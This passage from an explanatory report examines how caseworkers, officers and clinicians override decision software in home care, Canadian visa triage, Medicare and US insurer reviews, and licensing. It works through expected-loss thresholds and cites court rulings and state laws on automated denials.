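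The procedure harms only the claimants whose chance of deserving care is between 20 and 30 per cent. Take 100 people who each have a 25 per cent chance. Refusing them all wrongs 25 people, a loss of 100 units. Approving them all gives unneeded care to 75 people, a loss of 75 units, so without the procedure the operator should approve. The procedure adds 50 units to the loss from approving, raising it to 125, so the operator should now refuse all 100, including the 25 who need care.

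People in this range tend to have a plausible account but little evidence for it. Ruth might be one of them before her hospital letter arrives. A claimant with a letter, a diary of bad days and a daughter phoning in support might have a 90 per cent chance and would easily pass either threshold. The extra step is therefore hardest on people who have nobody to help them put a case together.

The procedure can be justified if the supervisor catches mistakes. In this group, she would have to stop 50 of the 75 undeserved approvals, without blocking any deserved ones, to recover the cost of her involvement. Her involvement is more likely to be worthwhile on large awards, where M is higher.

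It is often better to find out more. Without the approval step, the operator's best choice for a claimant with a 25 per cent chance is to approve, at an expected cost of 0.75. A telephone call that settled the question would remove that cost, so it is worth making if it costs less. An authority that gives operators time for such calls may prevent more errors of both kinds than one that adds an approval step.

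These calculations include costs to everyone, but an operator who misses his daily target because of the paperwork may put the cost of the procedure far above 0.5. If he acts as though it is 3, his threshold rises to 0.8.

### Saving an override for a later claim

Some offices limit how many overrides a caseworker can make, either through a written quota or through a manager's limited tolerance. An override used today may then be unavailable to a later claimant. Pokharel and colleagues derive a rule that a caseworker should use an override only if the gain is at least the value of keeping it. She rarely knows the gain exactly, so they suggest applying the rule to the expected gain, which for a recommended refusal is pL − (1 − p)M. If keeping an override is worth 0.5, the threshold for p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, just as it did when needing the supervisor's approval reduced the gain by 0.5.

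An invented example shows how the value of waiting changes. Each week, an office's operator meets one claim on which an override would help. Nine times in ten the gain is 2, perhaps because the claimant would otherwise get slightly too little care. One time in ten it is 22, because the claimant would otherwise be in danger, so the average gain is 4.

In the last week, the operator should use any override he has left. With two weeks and one override left, saving it for the last week gives an average gain of 4, so he should save it if this week's gain is only 2. At the start of those two weeks, the override is worth an average of 5.8, because he has a 90% chance of saving it and expecting 4, and a 10% chance of gaining 22 at once. With three weeks and one override left, the threshold for using it is therefore 5.8. The table gives the smallest gain that justifies an override.

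| Weeks left, including this one | One override left | Two overrides left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any gain | Any gain |
| 2 | 4 | Any gain |
| 3 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

With three weeks left under the quota, the operator should pass over a claimant who would gain 2, even though he knows the recommendation is wrong and even if he has two overrides left. If the gains were instead 3 or 5 with equal probability, the average would still be 4, but the threshold with three weeks and one override left would be 4.5. He would then override half of the claims that week, compared with one in ten when the gains are 2 or 22.

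Pokharel and colleagues simulated a longer version with five overrides over 20 periods. When rare gains were very large, the best policy was to save most overrides until near the end. A quarterly quota on exceptional claims could therefore cause a rush of overrides at the end of each quarter, and a claimant's chances would then depend on when she applied.

The model can help an authority work within a limit, but it does not justify imposing one. In homelessness services the limit can be physical, since a caseworker cannot give two households the same place. A home-care authority that caps the number of overrides has created the scarcity itself. If the statute gives the authority discretion, an operator who refuses even to consider Ruth because he has used up this month's quota is probably also fettering that discretion. Where money is the real constraint, the authority can budget for care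 hours and release part of the reserve each month. The operator then weighs the cost of each award, and awards made in November do not prevent a claimant in March from receiving one.

### Drafting the grounds for an exception

A closed list names every fact that justifies an exception. Staff can apply it quickly, claimants can see whether their circumstances are on it, and a supervisor can check the result. But it can only include facts that somebody has already thought of. Liao reports that on 3 June 2026 the Australian government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after its tool had repeatedly failed to detect how urgently some rapidly deteriorating people needed help. This pathway does not help someone with a different illness that progresses just as fast.

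A general clause describes the kind of case that deserves an exception without specifying which facts qualify. Washington State has one for home care. Its Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) uses an assessment tool called CARE to place each client in one of 17 groups, and each group has a base number of care hours for people living at home. Under the Washington Administrative Code, the department can approve more hours as an "exception to rule".

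The Washington Administrative Code's *Exception to Rule* (2014) requires that an exception not contradict a specific provision of federal law or state statute. The client's situation must differ from that of most clients, and the exception must serve both overall economy and the client's welfare. At least one of three further conditions must also be met: the exception improves the client's opportunities to function effectively, the client has an impairment that significantly interferes with the usual procedures for determining eligibility and payment, or the client is at serious risk of having to enter an institution.

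This wording would let Ruth argue that a visit on a good day is a usual procedure that does not work for her illness. Its weakness is that it compares her with other people. In DSHS's *Personal Care Exceptions to Rule* (2025), a guide for care providers, the reasons for denial are that the client's situation does not differ from the majority and that her authorised care is adequate for most people in her group. The department says that it considers individual circumstances, but care that is adequate for most people in a claimant's group can still be too little for her. A refusal should explain why the care is adequate for the claimant herself.

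The same department once used a formula that left no room for such an argument. If a client's paid carer lived with her, the department cut her hours by 15 per cent, based on a study of how much time live-in carers spent on household tasks. According to *Jenkins v. DSHS*, the department applied the cut without considering the individual's needs and as an irrebuttable presumption, which no evidence could displace. It had not explained how it arrived at 15 per cent. DSHS's *Emergency Rules* records that the state supreme court invalidated the rule in May 2007 because federal Medicaid law required an individual assessment of everyone who requested services. A drafter who wants to keep such a convenient assumption can make it rebuttable, so that it applies unless the evidence shows it is wrong for the claimant.

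A list of examples followed by a general clause gives operators something definite to apply without closing the door on unforeseen facts. The drafter should state that the examples are not exhaustive, because lawyers often interpret general words in the light of the examples beside them. If the statute allows it, Ruth's authority could adopt the following clause:

> 1. The points total is a recommendation. The operator decides the claim.
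> 2. The operator must approve a claim that scores below 5 if the evidence establishes a particular fact about the claimant that the points scale omits or weights wrongly, and because of that fact the claimant cannot live safely at home without help.
> 3. Such facts include needs that change from day to day, an illness that a clinician expects to worsen within three months, and help from a relative that is about to end. Facts unlike these may also qualify.
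> 4. Neither a general impression of frailty nor the claimant's persistence is enough.
> 5. If there is a real possibility that paragraph 2 applies but the evidence is incomplete, the operator must seek the missing evidence and award temporary care in the meantime.
> 6. An operator who cannot decide within five working days of receiving the claim must escalate it to the exceptions panel, which may make any decision the operator could have made.
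> 7. There is no limit on the number of exceptions.

Paragraph 2 uses "must" because, with "may", an operator could recognise that Ruth meets the conditions and still refuse her to avoid blame. The paragraph also contains Meehl's broken-leg test, with the programme's purpose added. The clause covers only claims that the aid would refuse, because an operator who wants to refuse a claim that scores 7 poses a different risk to the claimant.

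The standard of proof has to fit the threshold. A lawyer would probably read "the evidence establishes" to mean that a fact is more likely than not, which sets p at about 0.5. If L is 4 and M is 1, an authority that used only this test would refuse many people it ought to help. But the authority may have no power to make a permanent award to someone who probably does not qualify. Paragraph 5 therefore applies the lower threshold to temporary care and keeps the ordinary standard for the final decision.

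### A record of the reasons

A useful record lets another person check the override without repeating the assessment. For Ruth, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse, total 2 (points rule, version 3) |
| Decision | Approve, with care on flare days; review in six months |
| Fact that the aid omits | Arthritis flares on about ten days a month, when she cannot get out of bed or dress by herself |
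| Evidence | Hospital letter of 4 March; telephone call with daughter on 6 March |
| Evidence against | Assessor saw her dress without help on 27 February. The letter confirms that this is normal between flares |
| Effect on need | She lives alone, so on flare days nobody can wash her, dress her or bring her food |
| Ground | Paragraph 2; needs that change from day to day |
| Original ratings | Unchanged |
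| Decided by | Operator's name and role, 7 March |

The entry for opposing evidence discourages the operator from collecting only what supports his view. The line on ratings preserves the assessor's answers for whoever later revises the form. A record that said only "exceptional circumstances, client very unwell" would give a supervisor nothing to check.

Staff should record the ground for an override by choosing a code from a short menu, and describe the facts in free text. Codes make it possible to count overrides by type and compare their outcomes, as Rambjer did for the Swedish caseworkers. The menu needs an "other" option, or staff will force unforeseen facts into the nearest category.

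*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a similar record for people who review the work of AI agents. In its insurance example, an agent drafts an explanation of what a policy covers, and a reviewer adds a missing detail. The reviewer tags the change as a policy exception that depends on the customer's context, and records that he kept the agent's underlying decision. The organisation can later search these records by tag, model version, reviewer's role and policy clause.

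The mark showing that the reviewer kept the decision is worth copying, because changes to explanations and changes to decisions can point to different problems. If reviewers often rewrite explanations under one clause but keep the decision, the agent may be retrieving the wrong text or using an unclear template. If they often change the decision, the policy may be ambiguous or the agent may lack facts about the case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* counts both as overrides. A benefits authority should count only changes to the decision, because counting edited letters as overrides would make its operators look more independent than they are.

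The record need not take long to write. If each record takes five minutes, an operator who decides thirty claims a day and overrides three will spend fifteen minutes on records, about the time he has for one claim. The authority should lower his daily target to allow for this, or he will have a reason to stop overriding.

### Deadlines, interim payment and who may start an escalation

In Washington, a committee of three decides requests for extra care hours. Its members are nurses or people experienced with the CARE assessment. According to DSHS, they meet at least three times a week and by policy have seven business days to decide. This period starts only when the local office submits the request, so it excludes the time a case manager spends gathering information and the time a local supervisor takes to process the request. The committee can also send a request back with questions.

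A claimant in bed experiences the whole delay, so the authority should count the overall time limit from the day she asks and set a limit for each stage within it. It also has to decide what happens if staff miss a limit, because without a consequence the busiest office will treat the deadline as a goal rather than a requirement. The claim could move automatically to the panel, or temporary care could begin.

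The Washington Administrative Code also requires written notice within ten days when staff decide not to file a request. Without this safeguard, a case manager could end the matter by doing nothing, and the client would not know there was a decision to complain about.

The authority should decide on interim help by the same comparison of harm and waste as the final decision, but count only what would happen during the waiting period. Suppose that four weeks without care would do 2 units of harm to a claimant who needs it, while four weeks of unneeded care would waste 0.25 units. The authority should then give temporary care if the probability that the claimant needs it is above 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. It should therefore accept weaker evidence for temporary care than for a permanent award. If the benefit is cash, the rule should state in advance that the authority will not reclaim interim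 payments from someone who gave honest information, because a person on a low income might otherwise refuse help for fear of debt. For someone who already receives care, the simplest interim measure is to continue it at the existing level until the panel decides.

Claimants should be able to start the process themselves. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *What if I disagree with the result of the CARE assessment*, clients who believe they meet the conditions can ask their case manager or local office for more hours, verbally if they wish. If the local office refuses, the Washington Administrative Code (2014) lets the client contact the headquarters committee directly, so an operator or supervisor who dislikes exceptions cannot block every request.

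Relatives, care workers and assessors should also be able to refer a claim, since someone who is very ill or confused may not ask. The software can refer some claims too, for example when the assessor has ticked "needs vary" and the total is below 5. The panel should be free to decide what the claimant needs, however the claim reaches it. Washington's committee may approve less than the case manager requests but never more, so a request for too few hours limits what the client can receive.

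Rights after a refusal need to be drafted just as carefully. In Washington, clients can request a hearing about their CARE assessment but not about an initial refusal to make an exception. After such a refusal, they can only file a complaint or submit a new request with updated information. The Washington Administrative Code does give people receiving care at home the right to a hearing if their total hours fall because the department reduced or ended an exception it had granted. This protects people who have come to rely on extra care, but it leaves claimants whose initial request was wrongly refused by the committee with fewer ways to correct the mistake.

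### Inconsistency and articulate claimants

Easy overrides may bring back the differences between operators that the aid was supposed to remove, and they tend to favour claimants who write well or have a determined relative. The Hindustan Times explains that Australia wanted consistency and so removed its assessors' power to override.

Making overrides harder would reduce their number but would not make them fairer between claimants. Each additional form or signature raises the threshold, and claimants with strong documents can still meet it. Those who drop out have a 25 per cent chance on paper because they have no relative to telephone and no recent hospital letter. An authority that worries about articulate claimants having an advantage should make exceptions depend less on what claimants volunteer. Assessors can ask everyone the same question about bad days, and operators can request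 the medical evidence themselves.

Requiring a specific, checkable fact stops an operator from approving a claim because the letter is moving, but the fact is easier to prove for someone with a regular doctor than for someone who has been waiting a year for a diagnosis. The rule should therefore accept other evidence, such as a neighbour's account or a second visit on a bad day.

Operators in different offices are more likely to agree if they can read one another's decisions. The authority can publish short, anonymous summaries of exceptions it has granted and refused, and require operators to give a reason when they depart from a similar past decision. It should treat past decisions as guidance, because if nobody may question them, they would become another rigid rule.

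Some inconsistency will remain. If twenty claimants have flares like Ruth's and operators recognise only ten of them, ten people will get care and ten with the same needs will not. A binding points rule would remove this inconsistency by refusing all twenty. Once the authority has granted the first few exceptions, it can do better by searching its refused claims for the same illness, contacting those claimants, and adding the missing question to the form.

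## Different rules for approvals and refusals

The override threshold, M/(L + M), depends on which mistake does more harm, so an agency can sensibly treat its software's approvals and refusals differently. A common arrangement lets software approve a claim but leaves every refusal to a person. If Ruth's authority adopted it, a claimant with a total of 7 would get care without waiting for an operator, while an operator would review Ruth's file because her total is 2. The points rule alone could no longer refuse her, but her claim would still depend on how the operator treated a file that the software had not approved.

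The arrangement works best when most claims deserve approval and a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval. It works less well when a wrongful approval can injure somebody else, as with a driving or firearms licence.

### What Canada's visa software may settle

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses this arrangement for visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for applications from every other country, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026).

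A visa depends mainly on eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility covers matters such as whether the applicant will leave Canada at the end of her stay, and admissibility covers security and criminal checks. The software may approve eligibility, but it may not refuse it or decide admissibility. If it classes an application as routine, it approves eligibility, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can reconsider eligibility if she finds something that affects it. Applications not classed as routine go to an officer for a full assessment.

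Applicants whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years are among those who may qualify for the quick route. Officers can assess eligibility 87 per cent faster for these simpler files, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other programmes in which the software can also make the final approval itself: the electronic travel authorisation, which most visitors who do not need a visa must obtain, and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians.

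The visa software combines rules that officers wrote with rules learned from past applications. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on released government documents, describes how IRCC built the first model for China. The Beijing office wrote rules using statistics and its knowledge of past cases. Statistical software then built a decision tree by searching past applications for combinations of facts that reliably led to the same outcome.

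The tree therefore learned which applicants officers had approved, not which visitors went home on time. If officers had been too strict with one group, the software would find fewer reliable patterns of approval in that group and would send more of its members to the slower queue, although it could not refuse them.

This design helps unusual applicants who deserve a visa. The software's training data probably includes few people like them, so their applications should go to an officer who can read their explanations. Wrongful approvals are harder to catch. If an applicant looks routine on the recorded facts but an unrecorded fact makes her ineligible, the officer who checks admissibility may have no reason to look for it. IRCC therefore has officers fully review a percentage of the applications selected for automatic approval.

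### What the officer sees

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the impact assessment that IRCC published for the visa software. According to that assessment, officers do not know the sorting rules or receive the software's analysis. IRCC also teaches officers that an application that was not automatically approved does not necessarily deserve refusal, and it does not allow its tools to recommend refusals.

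An officer can still infer the result when the analysis is hidden. Routine files reach her with eligibility already approved, so if she has to assess eligibility herself, the software probably did not approve it. The only exceptions are routine files that IRCC has sent for full review, if it leaves them unmarked.

Officers may also infer something about a file from how it is grouped. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that some tools sort applications by complexity and the expertise needed, and add notes drawn from the case management system. IRCC says that this does not influence decisions. Meurrens Law describes released documents in which Chinese applications were sorted into low, medium and high risk. An officer would probably approach a "complex" file differently from a "high-risk" one, even if both contained the same papers.

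IRCC puts more separation between its fraud detection tool and the officer deciding the visa. Its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool searches for patterns found in earlier cases of confirmed fraud. A match goes to a risk assessment unit, which decides whether to investigate, and the officer receives the results of any investigation. If the unit telephones a bank and learns that an applicant's letter is false, the officer has a fact she can test and put to the applicant. A warning that the application resembles past frauds would give her much less to test or raise with the applicant.

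### The UK's coloured ratings

From 2015 the UK's Home Office used a streaming tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly on the basis of nationality. The tool could not refuse anyone, and caseworkers made the decisions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that applicants rated red faced closer scrutiny and a greater risk of refusal. In August 2020 the Home Office withdrew the tool for redesign without accepting these allegations, so no court ruled on them.

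Extra scrutiny can make a risk rating look accurate when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 people of each of two nationalities apply, and 100 in each group are ineligible. One nationality is rated red, so caseworkers read its files closely and find all 100. The other is rated green, so they skim its files and find only 50. The records now show refusal rates of 10 per cent and 5 per cent. A tool built from those records would rate the first nationality as twice as risky, although both had the same proportion of ineligible applicants.

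The same problem could arise in Canada, because IRCC's software learns from past decisions and officers examine routine applications less closely. The full reviews of routine files can help correct it if officers examine them as closely as other files and IRCC uses the results when it updates the rules.

### Counting the same doubt twice

When the software does not approve an application, that is some evidence that the applicant is ineligible, but an officer can easily give it too much weight. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 850 are eligible. The software approves 500 eligible people and sends the other 500 applicants to officers. Of the applicants sent to officers, 350 are eligible. That is 70 per cent, compared with 85 per cent of all applicants.

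Suppose the software passed over an applicant because she had never travelled abroad. The officer knows that applicants who are passed over have a 70 per cent chance of being eligible, but then opens the file, sees the lack of travel and treats it as a fresh reason for doubt. This counts the same fact twice. The sorting already reduced the odds of eligibility from 17:3 to 7:3, a factor of 7/17. If the officer applies that factor again, the odds fall to 49:51, or a 49 per cent chance of eligibility. An officer who considers the two possible mistakes equally bad will then refuse someone who still has a 70 per cent chance of being eligible.

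Mixing in some routine files does little to change this. If IRCC sent 50 of the 500 approved files for full review, the officer's queue would contain 400 eligible people out of 550, or 73 per cent. A short reason for the referral, such as "No previous travel on record", might help more, because the officer would know which fact the software has already used and could look for other evidence. But she may fix on that fact and neglect the rest of the file, which is the kind of influence IRCC tries to prevent by hiding the analysis.

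Nobody has published a measurement of how much Canada's sorting changes officers' decisions. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file if it is flagged as high-risk. She cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. However, she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. IRCC replied that it trains officers to assess every application fairly and that its tools do not make or alter decisions. The article also reports that no independent review has examined whether the sorting produces uneven outcomes.

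Albright's finding that lenient recommendations swayed Kentucky's bail judges makes the lawyers' concern plausible. Canada's software similarly nudges officers towards approving routine applicants. But it gives officers no explicit recommendation about other applicants, and the Kentucky results for defendants with lenient recommendations do not show how officers will treat those applicants.

### Canada's impact assessment

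Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, IRCC rated the visa software at level II, the level for moderate and reversible effects. Das and colleagues found that the assessment rated the software's effect on people's rights and freedoms even lower, at "little to no impact". IRCC's reasons included that the software only sorts applications and makes positive decisions.

That reasoning leaves out the effect of being sorted into the slower group. If the quick route frees officers to work on complex applications, everyone may wait less. But if managers use the time saved to cut staff, applicants outside the quick route may gain nothing. The form gives little room to discuss this, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

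Das and colleagues also studied what applicants wrote on Reddit. One user wanted her parents to visit because she was pregnant and due in November. Canada had already refused their earlier application, and she feared a second refusal would harm their future chances. If an official reversed a refusal and granted the visa in December, her parents would arrive too late to help at the birth. Her account does not show that the software affected either application, and Das and colleagues do not treat Reddit users as representative. Her situation still illustrates why an assessment should cover when people need a decision as well as whether an official can change it later.

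The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model's technical design in 2018. It praised the decision tree for its transparency but suggested experimenting with more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The review predates the directive and, according to the catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), does not cover everything the directive requires departments to consider. It also paid little attention to how officers make decisions after the sorting.

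### What Canadian courts have required

Canadian judges have mostly examined Chinook, a different tool from the visa model. Chinook displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet and offers officers ready-made refusal reasons they can adapt. IRCC says Chinook neither uses AI nor recommends decisions.

In *Mehrara v Canada*, an Iranian woman challenged the refusal of her study permit and her son's visa, arguing that the Chinook software had fettered the officer's discretion. The Federal Court (2024) found this argument speculative, but it set the refusals aside because the officer had not explained why she rejected detailed evidence about the woman's career plans. An applicant can therefore succeed by showing that the officer's reasons were inadequate, without proving what the software did.

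Applicants find it much harder to win by challenging the software's role. In *Luk v Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) found no evidence that an algorithm had decided the application, and the judge added that help from AI would not by itself make the procedure unfair. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) draws the same lesson from several other rulings: an applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, such as a failure to consider important evidence. In *Safarian*, for instance, the court accepted that standard wording can be proper but set aside a refusal because its reasons were illogical.

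An applicant may have no way to obtain the evidence she needs. Each day, IRCC deleted the material that Chinook generated. In *Mehrara* the judge did not consider the missing material relevant, because no risk indicator appeared on the file and the error was plain from the officer's reasons. But he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly when an application does carry a risk indicator. An agency that uses software to sort applications should record each application's group, the version of the rules, and every label or note the officer could see.

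### Medicare's WISeR model

Refusing to approve a treatment can leave a patient in pain or allow an illness to worsen, so there is a strong case for requiring a clinician to make that decision. The US government is testing this arrangement in Medicare, its health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers selected services that the government considers prone to waste or misuse, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

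A doctor or hospital can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Technology companies review these requests and claims using AI and other software, and they apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a service does not qualify. If a company turns down an advance request, the doctor or hospital can add evidence and resubmit it.

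The clinicians work for companies that earn more when Medicare spends less. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. With a hypothetical share of 10 per cent, a company could earn $1,000 by preventing a $10,000 operation and nothing by approving it.

This creates a conflict of interest even if no clinician thinks about the money. The company decides how its software sorts requests, what the clinician sees first and how long she has for each case. It could send her more borderline requests with a suggested ground for refusal while a person still made every negative decision. The quality adjustments and the risk of losing the contract discourage it from doing so. A fixed fee for each review would remove most of the conflict but also weaken the company's incentive to find real waste.

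Savings are not enough to show whether the arrangement works, because Medicare saves the same amount whether a company stops a useless operation or a necessary one.

### State laws on refusing treatment

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It applies when state-regulated health plans and insurers use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about a group. It may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must determine medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation.

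Insurers can still use software to find requests that are easy to approve, although the Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether fully automatic approvals are allowed. Only clinicians may determine medical necessity under the Act, and deciding that treatment is necessary arguably counts as doing so. The ban on delay also addresses a problem that Canada's arrangement does not solve. If software sends a patient's request to a clinician with a three-week queue, the patient goes without treatment for three weeks even though nobody has refused it.

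Other states have adopted similar protections with important differences in wording:

- Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".
- Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, follows California in forbidding software to deny, delay or modify care.
- Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, provides that an AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.
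- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each proposed denial on grounds of medical necessity individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

Suppose software suggests refusing a knee operation and a physician agrees after reading one line of the file. An insurer in Nebraska could argue that the physician's opinion was a second basis for the refusal. In Texas, it would have to show that the software had not made the determination, even in part. Arizona's wording focuses on whether the physician did their own work, which is probably the most useful question for a patient. But a regulator would need records of what the physician read to check this, and the insurer's staff targets could still leave too little time for independent judgement.

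These laws also do not cover every health plan. States generally cannot regulate plans that employers fund themselves, or Medicare, which is a federal programme. A patient in Texas or Arizona whose request goes through WISeR therefore relies on Medicare's rules, even though both states have passed laws about refusals by insurers.

### Licences that protect other people

Wrongly approving home care wastes money, but wrongly granting a licence can harm someone other than the applicant, such as a pedestrian or a surgeon's patient. In August 2021 a man in Plymouth, England, killed five people with a shotgun that the police had returned to him the previous month. An inquest jury later found serious failures in the force's licensing unit.

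Suppose that wrongly refusing a licence does 1 unit of harm (L = 1) and wrongly granting one does 4 (M = 4). If p is now the chance that the applicant would use the licence safely, the threshold for approval is 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. When p is 70 per cent, refusing has an expected harm of 0.7 and approving has an expected harm of 1.2, so the official should refuse even though the applicant would probably use the licence safely. In the home-care example, where L was 4 and M was 1, the threshold was 20 per cent.

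The losses assigned to each kind of error also affect which decisions an agency can most safely automate. Suppose software approves people with an estimated 95 per cent chance of being safe and refuses those with a 5 per cent chance. If the estimates are right, each automatic approval has an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and each automatic refusal has one of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. With the home-care values, the two figures are reversed. When other people bear the greater risk, it is therefore safer to let software refuse applications but require a person to approve them.

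Stopping an application should normally mean holding it until a person decides. A final refusal by software could fetter a discretion that the statute grants, and in Europe it could breach Article 22 of the GDPR. It would also shut out applicants whom the rule fits badly. A short hold usually leaves a new applicant's position unchanged. Suspending an existing licence is more serious because it can take away someone's livelihood. If that raises L to 3, the threshold falls to 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

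### Granting a waiver

A waiver gives a licence to someone the ordinary rule excludes. Suppose a rule bars anyone who has had a seizure in the past year from driving. Tom had his only seizure three months ago, after a doctor changed his medicine, and he has since gone back to the old one. His medical records confirm this, but the rule applies whatever caused the seizure. He has a genuine case for an exception, but under the 80 per cent threshold he needs strong evidence that he can now drive safely.

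Ruth's authority would give her temporary care while it waited for a hospital letter. Tom's authority should not let him drive while it waits for a specialist's opinion, because an accident in those weeks could kill someone. It should instead set a short deadline for the opinion and pay the specialist if Tom cannot.

A restricted licence may be better than either granting or refusing a full one. Suppose the authority can limit Tom to short local journeys. This reduces the harm of licensing an unsafe driver from 4 to 1.5, but causes a harm of 0.2 if he is a safe driver, because he cannot travel freely. The table gives the expected harm of each decision.

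| Chance that Tom is safe | Refuse | Restricted licence | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Under these assumptions, the authority should refuse Tom below about 65 per cent, give him a restricted licence between 65 and 93 per cent, and give him a full one above that. The restricted licence helps some people whom the authority would otherwise refuse, but it also raises the standard for a full licence from 80 to 93 per cent, because the authority now has a safer alternative. A professional regulator might use supervised practice in the same way. Restrictions on a firearms licence may reduce the danger much less, since the holder still has the gun.

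The rules for overriding the software should also differ between approvals and refusals. A licensing official who notices a danger that the software missed should be able to hold an application at once, without a supervisor's approval. If she wants to grant a licence that the software recommended refusing, a second qualified person should examine the evidence first. They should add any conditions on the licence and a review date to the usual record of reasons.

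Officials may still refuse too many people, because they are blamed more for an accident after a waiver than for keeping a safe driver off the road. The override studies do not measure how well licensing officials judge such cases. The 80 per cent threshold should also apply only where the assumed harms of wrongful approvals and refusals are realistic. If a licence mainly protects customers from bad haircuts, a wrongful refusal could easily do more harm than a wrongful approval.

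## Supervising and training staff

Even if Ruth's authority adopts the override clause in full, including the paragraph that sets no limit on exceptions, its managers can still bring overrides close to zero. They can set operators a target for agreeing with the points rule, or a daily quota that leaves no time to read the notes. They can require a supervisor's approval for each override and leave the requests unanswered for a week. They can also hold operators accountable only for decisions that depart from the score.

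Managers usually have ordinary reasons for these measures, such as a backlog or a fixed budget, and may not intend to discourage overrides. But operators judge what their employer wants by their appraisals and caseloads as much as by the manual.

The time spent on a claim can be enough to show that nobody read the file. Cigna, an American insurer, is defending a lawsuit by patients over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as described in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is right, a doctor took part in every denial but could not have read any of the files. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked a California court in October 2026 to let them sue on behalf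 of 3 million members.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

The most detailed account of targets comes from naviHealth, an American company that manages rehabilitation care for insurers. Many of its patients are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. They may need weeks of therapy in a nursing home after a hospital stay, and the insurer must decide when to stop paying.

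The company's software, nH Predict, compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Case managers ran the software, collected the medical records, and either argued for more care or recommended ending payment. A physician employed as a reviewer then made the final decision. Officially, neither the case managers nor the physician had to follow the prediction.

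Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their reports for the health news outlet STAT, described how this changed after UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. Internal documents set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

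An association of care providers told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay the software predicted would last 13.2 days, although her prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. To allow 16 extra days and stay within a 1 per cent margin, a case manager would need patients whose predicted stays totalled 1,600 days. That is about 94 patients at 17 days each, the stay predicted for one case manager's patient with a broken shoulder. Under the 3 per cent target, it would have been about 31. With fewer patients, some of the others would have to leave earlier than predicted. The target thus worked rather like a quota on overrides, because a patient's chance of an extension depended on who else was on the case manager's list.

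Meeting a target this narrow also depends on luck. Suppose the predictions average 17 days and are right on average, but the differences between the time each patient needs and the time predicted have a standard deviation of 8 days. For a group of 100 patients, the average difference will then have a standard deviation of 0.8 days, while the target allows only 0.17 days. A case manager who judged every patient correctly would miss the target about 42 per cent of the time.

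Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week. When patients appealed against a denial, managers asked the case manager what had gone wrong. If a nurse thought a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document suggested pointing out that the prediction was based on similar patients and asking why this one would be different. The question was reasonable, but staff were not free to act on the answer.

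The physicians' review was sometimes a weak safeguard. In 2021, staff complained that reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document in the file.

Several former employees thought the software gave a useful picture of what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how managers used it.

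### The company's reply and the lawsuit

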